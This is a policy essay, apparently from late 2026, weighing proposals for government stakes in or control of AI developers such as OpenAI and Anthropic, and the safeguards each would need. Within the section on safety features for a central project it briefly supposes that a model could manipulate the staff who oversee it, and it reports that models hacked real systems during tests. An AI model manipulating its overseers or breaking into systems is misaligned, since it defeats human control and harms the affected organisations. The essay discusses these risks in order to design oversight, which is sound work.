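In June 2026, American politicians on the left and the right proposed giving the public a direct stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, President Trump said he would probably invite "all the big" AI developers to the White House, and described plans under which "pieces could be given to the American public". He added that he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic issues. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the returns on such stakes might pay for a dividend to American households.

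OpenAI had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. In April it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5 per cent would be worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each of about 341 million US residents.

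The table shows what each resident would get from different stakes. The last column assumes that a fund pays out 4 per cent of its value every year.

| Stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $965 billion, its value in July | $48.3 billion | $141 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, after its first day of trading | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
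| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |

Even a half stake in OpenAI would pay each person only about a dollar a week. Until the company paid dividends, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow to make these payments. The payments could become much larger if AI took over much of the world's work, which is also when people who had lost their wages would most need the money. A stake is therefore more useful as insurance against that future than as income today. As they stand, these plans would insure only Americans, although most ChatGPT users live in other countries.

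The government already owns shares in other technology companies. In May it agreed to give IBM and eight other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares. OpenAI would donate its shares instead. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism for this existed in June. The plan might need an act of Congress, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026).

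The proposals appear to have made little progress since the summer. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have given the government shares, and Congress is not known to have passed a law allowing it. The pension funds in Hornstein's report were expected to profit from AI long before any public stakes took effect.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company can lose money by regulating it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this possible conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5 per cent stake and about $43 billion on a 50 per cent stake. Officials who had promised voters a dividend might hesitate to delay a dangerous model.

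The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. That tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives officials little reason to favour one over another, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give them a reason to protect it from competitors. Altman's plan for all leading developers to contribute would reduce this problem, though officials might still favour those companies over new ones.

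Ownership could also give politicians more influence over a company. When US Steel merged with a Japanese rival, it gave the government a "golden share" that lets officials veto some decisions, such as closing a plant. A similar share in an AI company could let officials block a model's release, or perhaps stop the company from withdrawing one. Deutscher found it unclear whether officials wanted this power. An independent fund that held non-voting shares would limit political control, but regulators would still know that strict rules could reduce the public's dividend.

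Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticizes the stakes more harshly, describing them as a cut Trump was demanding in return for not attacking the companies. It also raises the question of who would bear the loss if AI share prices fell. If the companies donated the shares, the public could lose only what it had been given, unless the government had already borrowed or planned spending based on their value.

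The export controls on Anthropic's Fable model make the first criticism harder to dismiss, because AI companies may not feel free to refuse a request for shares. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, the day before news of OpenAI's offer, but no public evidence connects the two events.

### Who pays for development

Private investors bear most of the direct cost of developing commercial AI, and they lose their money if a company fails. A crash could also hurt workers and savers who never chose to invest in AI. Taxpayers would pay for a military programme whether or not it succeeded. A programme on the scale of Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year, or roughly $290 per US resident. Each year's cost would be more than twice the total value of a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI.

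Some workers will lose their jobs to AI under any arrangement that makes the technology widely available. A military project that kept its models to itself would slow those losses, but it would also delay cheaper services and new medicines. Taxes and unemployment insurance could help these workers without any change in who develops AI.

### People harmed by AI products and weapons

The harms of commercial AI are better documented than those of military AI, partly because victims and their families can go to court. Besides the case against Character.AI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.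 A fault in ChatGPT's responses could therefore affect a great many vulnerable people, although the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress, and it may have helped some of them.

Commercial products can also harm people who never use them. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the feature after governments began to investigate.

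Military AI can contribute directly to people's deaths, but there is much less evidence about how often it does. In Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant the system marked. The army said it assessed expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Outsiders can't tell how many of the tens of thousands of deaths in Gaza followed an AI's recommendation, or how many of those people would have died anyway. One such system could still have contributed to far more deaths than all the lawsuits against chatbot companies allege.

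The victims of military AI are mostly foreigners, who can't vote against the government responsible and can rarely sue it. The US Congress lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians its operations have injured and to the families of those killed, but it has often spent little of this money.

Armed forces can buy companies' models, so keeping AI development private doesn't prevent these deaths, but it does allow a supplier to withdraw. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An army that had developed its own AI and owned its own data centres could have carried on.

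## Proposals for state control, and the safeguards each would need

Proposals for state control of AI range from a single secret project to a few extra conditions on government contracts. They differ mainly in who could order the development of a powerful new model and who could stop it.

### One secret project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan would give the state the most control. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading American developers to merge more or less voluntarily. They might form a joint venture with the government and the cloud-computing companies. The firms could stay legally private, as Lockheed is, but a few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site and work on what would effectively be a defence project. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

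Aschenbrenner thinks no chief executive should command superintelligence, because it would at first be the most powerful weapon of all. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for hundreds of years, while the special boards of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also doubts that a company could keep its models from Chinese spies, or that regulators could cope with a year in which the situation changed every week.

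In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for something similar, a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). That wording makes speed the purpose of the programme, so its leaders would find a pause hard to justify.

The main danger of a single project is that it would make a coup easier. Aschenbrenner replies that the same institutions already keep nuclear weapons in check. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could replace the people who might refuse to take part in a coup.

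As a safeguard, he proposes having the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Because confirmation happens only once, before anything has gone wrong, the project would also need an outside body with the power to stop work later.

### What became of the 2024 forecasts

Aschenbrenner said that his main claim was a forecast and not a recommendation. He expected a government project whether or not anybody wanted one.

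| Forecast in 2024 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI beats people with doctorates at problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Happened on many tests |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Partly happened: models broke into real companies' systems during tests |
| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Partly happened: politicians are debating public ownership |
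| The project is under way between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign of one |

The alarming events happened roughly when expected, but the government responded with contracts and voluntary tests. In September the White House published an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

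A few days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, although its name suggests a crash programme.

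Aschenbrenner's deadline is two years away, so his forecast could still come true. The evidence so far fits better with Forethought's 2024 view that a single project was not inevitable. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also protect their security interests through contracts, as the Pentagon now does.

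### Public ownership

Civilians could still run publicly owned AI companies, and the companies could work mostly in the open. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic under which regulators would block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He goes too far in describing this as permission to kill 50 people, because ordinary law would still cover smaller harms. He is more persuasive when he says the public can't tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise their share prices.

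In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose a form of public ownership that would split each company in two. Its researchers would join a national laboratory overseen by Congress, with civil-service pay. Its data centres would become regulated utilities, like waterworks, with local or regional owners. Schneier and Sanders expect more open models, no advertising, and fewer training runs that duplicate a competitor's.

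Their plan applies only if the companies fail financially, and investors currently value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Buying both at those valuations would cost about $2.6 trillion, 13 times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress oversees. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict the loss of countless livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair, but this moral argument wouldn't settle a lawsuit.

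A more serious problem is that a public agency answers to whoever is in power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and government and might end in Chinese-style social control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The founding law could reduce this danger by keeping at least two laboratories separate, giving their directors fixed terms, and requiring them to publish. Separating research from the data centres and having utilities run the latter would also help, because a president who wanted to misuse a model would need the utilities' cooperation.

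In March 2026, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic, OpenAI head Sam Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The remark did not commit him to supporting such a project, and Futurism reports that he thought nationalisation unlikely "on the current trajectory".

### A partnership with allies

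In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies, and companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and OpenAI. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the costs and the work but the United States leads. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would expand and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, partly by getting first claim on new chips. Agreements with rivals such as China would come last.

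Belfield ranked three kinds of project, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they favour a national project over private companies on safety and security, but not on war or misuse. The allied project does best because a leader couldn't easily plan a surprise attack without the partners noticing, so China would have less to fear. Belfield also wanted allies to share costs that he expected to become too high for almost any company. That reason is weaker now that the largest technology companies are spending so much.

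The allies might have little real power, however. Belfield expects the United States to consult them but make the final decisions itself. They could threaten to leave, and losing Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips would badly hurt the project, but Taiwan also depends on American protection.

A stronger safeguard would enforce the allies' consent through hardware. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, which would give each ally a veto. Engineers would first have to develop such chips, and the US government would have to accept them.

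### Control without a takeover

Soft nationalisation can build up from many separate agreements, without a single plan. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The National Security Agency's voluntary review followed in June. State shareholdings could add more control. For example, Senator Sanders's bill would give a public fund voting rights and company board seats.

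Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities that national defence requires. A president who reserved the best chips for one government project could stop every company from training frontier models, even though the companies would remain privately owned. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

Soft nationalisation is attractive because it gives the government earlier warnings and better security while the companies keep their staff and investors. But it can happen without a vote, because officials can add one demand at a time and a company that wants contracts may accept conditions that no law requires.

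Congress could address this by listing what agencies may demand, requiring them to publish their agreements, and letting the powers expire unless Congress renews them. It would also need members who follow the subject closely. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee from both houses to deal with AI that automates AI research. Such a committee could question companies and security agencies together.

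### Shares for the whole world

Nick Bostrom would instead make nationalisation harder. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more listed companies build AGI and that people and governments everywhere buy their shares. China could invest too, though each country's stake might be capped at 20 per cent. Bostrom hopes that a rival with a share of the profits would be less inclined to race. He also trusts long-established property law more than an institution that governments would have to invent in a hurry.

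Under this model, both the company and the government can block a dangerous step. The company can refuse to build or sell a product, and the government can ban it or halt development until the company meets safety standards. In return, the government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, and only by them, would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. The difference would matter little to the world's poor, who own almost no shares and would have hardly any influence either way.

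Votes could also be distributed much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would control about 91 per cent of the votes. A legal cap on any one group's votes would prevent this.

The two vetoes might not last either. A company's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes its place, as OpenAI did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Bostrom sees this as a possible argument for having only one or a very few leading companies, but that would bring back the danger of a private monopoly. The government might also break its promise in an emergency. To discourage this, Bostrom suggests signing treaties and placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if Washington took over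 the company. But more sites would give spies more places to break in.

### The case against government control

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, rejects both full state ownership and "soft" forms such as public shareholdings. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the state owned part of AI companies, officials would end up choosing the winning firms, methods and uses. He would deal with harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

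The leading company changes often, which supports Thierer's view of competition, but competition does little to protect people who aren't customers. His approach would be much safer if the general rules allowed inspectors to stop a dangerous model before its release.

It would also need protection against one company pulling far ahead. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that accounts for more efficient training methods. Selling weights would limit the lead but create more copies that thieves could steal.

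### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but describes seven features that would make a central project less dangerous. Outsiders could check each of them, at least in part.

*Information escalation* means getting warnings to top leaders quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, and also whenever effective computing power grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel on a channel like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also take a safety dispute anonymously to a panel outside their chain of command. An inspector could run surprise drills and compare the reports with the original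 test records.

*Pause protocols* would let any technical staff member halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior officials. The team would have to present a safety case before training, after its first stage, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. Inspectors could test the protocol by asking a junior engineer to call a pause and timing how long the halt took.

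Under *board oversight*, Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts the legal power to forbid large training runs, and the riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants, is a partial model. The Senate confirms its members, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party, but the Department of Energy may reject its advice. Confirmation hearings and a published record of votes would help outsiders judge whether an AI board was independent.

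*Audit and risk monitoring* would be split between two teams. Auditors would examine the project's safety methods, and monitors would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Congress could create a special inspector general, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The Government Accountability Office could also investigate, but it would need more AI specialists. Outsiders could score the monitors' forecasts of smaller events. If failures that the monitors rated 5 per cent likely happened a third of the time, their estimates of larger dangers would be unreliable too.

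A *geopolitics division* would track foreign progress and plan for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, stolen weights and a coup from inside the project. It would be separate from the teams building the AI, who might exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster. Congress's intelligence committees could compare its estimates with those of other agencies. A similar check might have helped in 1944, when Groves still would not rule out a German bomb.

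A *verification project* would develop ways to tell whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as chips that need a licence to run. This project would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because the work needn't reveal how to build powerful AI and foreign scientists could test the devices themselves. American and Soviet scientists similarly worked together in 1988 to test methods of measuring underground nuclear explosions.

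An *automated research plan* would limit how much authority the project gave to AI systems that improve AI, and how much those systems could speed up research. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Auditors could compare the amount of work recorded in the AI systems' logs with the hours people spent checking that work.

These rules would be easier to apply in a central project, because no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so obeying the rules would delay AGI. A government racing China might not accept that delay. Most of the checks also depend on officials with access to secret records, and a president might dismiss some of those officials, as Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

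### Limits on a project's powers

Forethought suggests restricting what a central project may do. The project could train models, test their safety, and then share versions close to its best with many private companies. These companies would adapt the models and compete to sell access, so the public would keep some benefits of a market. The law could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians.

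Forethought doubts that such limits would hold. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to a rival, while a monopoly that stops sharing its best model loses much less. Forethought has not seen a plan robust enough to keep a project within its limits once the project had huge power.

This is the main reason Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful overall, though it is very uncertain. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the risk was much higher, and who believed that only a central project could slow down, might reasonably disagree. Forethought would also reconsider if separate companies proved impossible to protect from theft, or if China couldn't speed up in response. It thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

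### A checklist, and one case

The questions below can help judge any new proposal. The right-hand column applies them to a leading company that keeps selling its products but moves its research into a classified government facility.

| Question | Classified research facility |
|---|---|
| What changes: funding, ownership, goals, users, secrecy or the number of rivals? | Secrecy, and probably who sets the goals |
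| Which danger does it reduce? | Theft of weights and training methods |
| Could a smaller change do the same? | Partly, if security agencies helped the company where it is |
| How would other countries react? | China might treat it as a weapons programme |
| Who outside could find a fault and stop the work? | Some members of Congress, and inspectors with clearances |
| What would the public lose? | Published safety research, and perhaps early access to new models |
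| When does it end? | Never, unless a law sets a date |

A move to state control would change researchers' working lives considerably. Belfield describes secure government rooms as cramped, windowless and sometimes stuffy. Staff often can't bring in their own phones or use ordinary messaging software. Vetting can cover their finances, sex lives and drug use. If, for example, a quarter of a company's researchers couldn't get clearance and a tenth of the rest resigned, the company would lose about a third of its team, including people who know how its models fail.

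Moving all the research into secure rooms could still improve security a lot, but it wouldn't stop a spy like Klaus Fuchs from memorizing ideas and passing them on. The research would lose a lot of outside scrutiny in exchange for incomplete protection.

A narrower form of state control is easier to defend. The government could guard the weights and the computers that hold them, while most safety researchers stayed outside and continued to publish. Independent testers with security clearances could report to a board with the power to stop training, and the arrangement could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Moving the whole laboratory would make more sense if spies were stealing training methods and these measures had failed to stop them.
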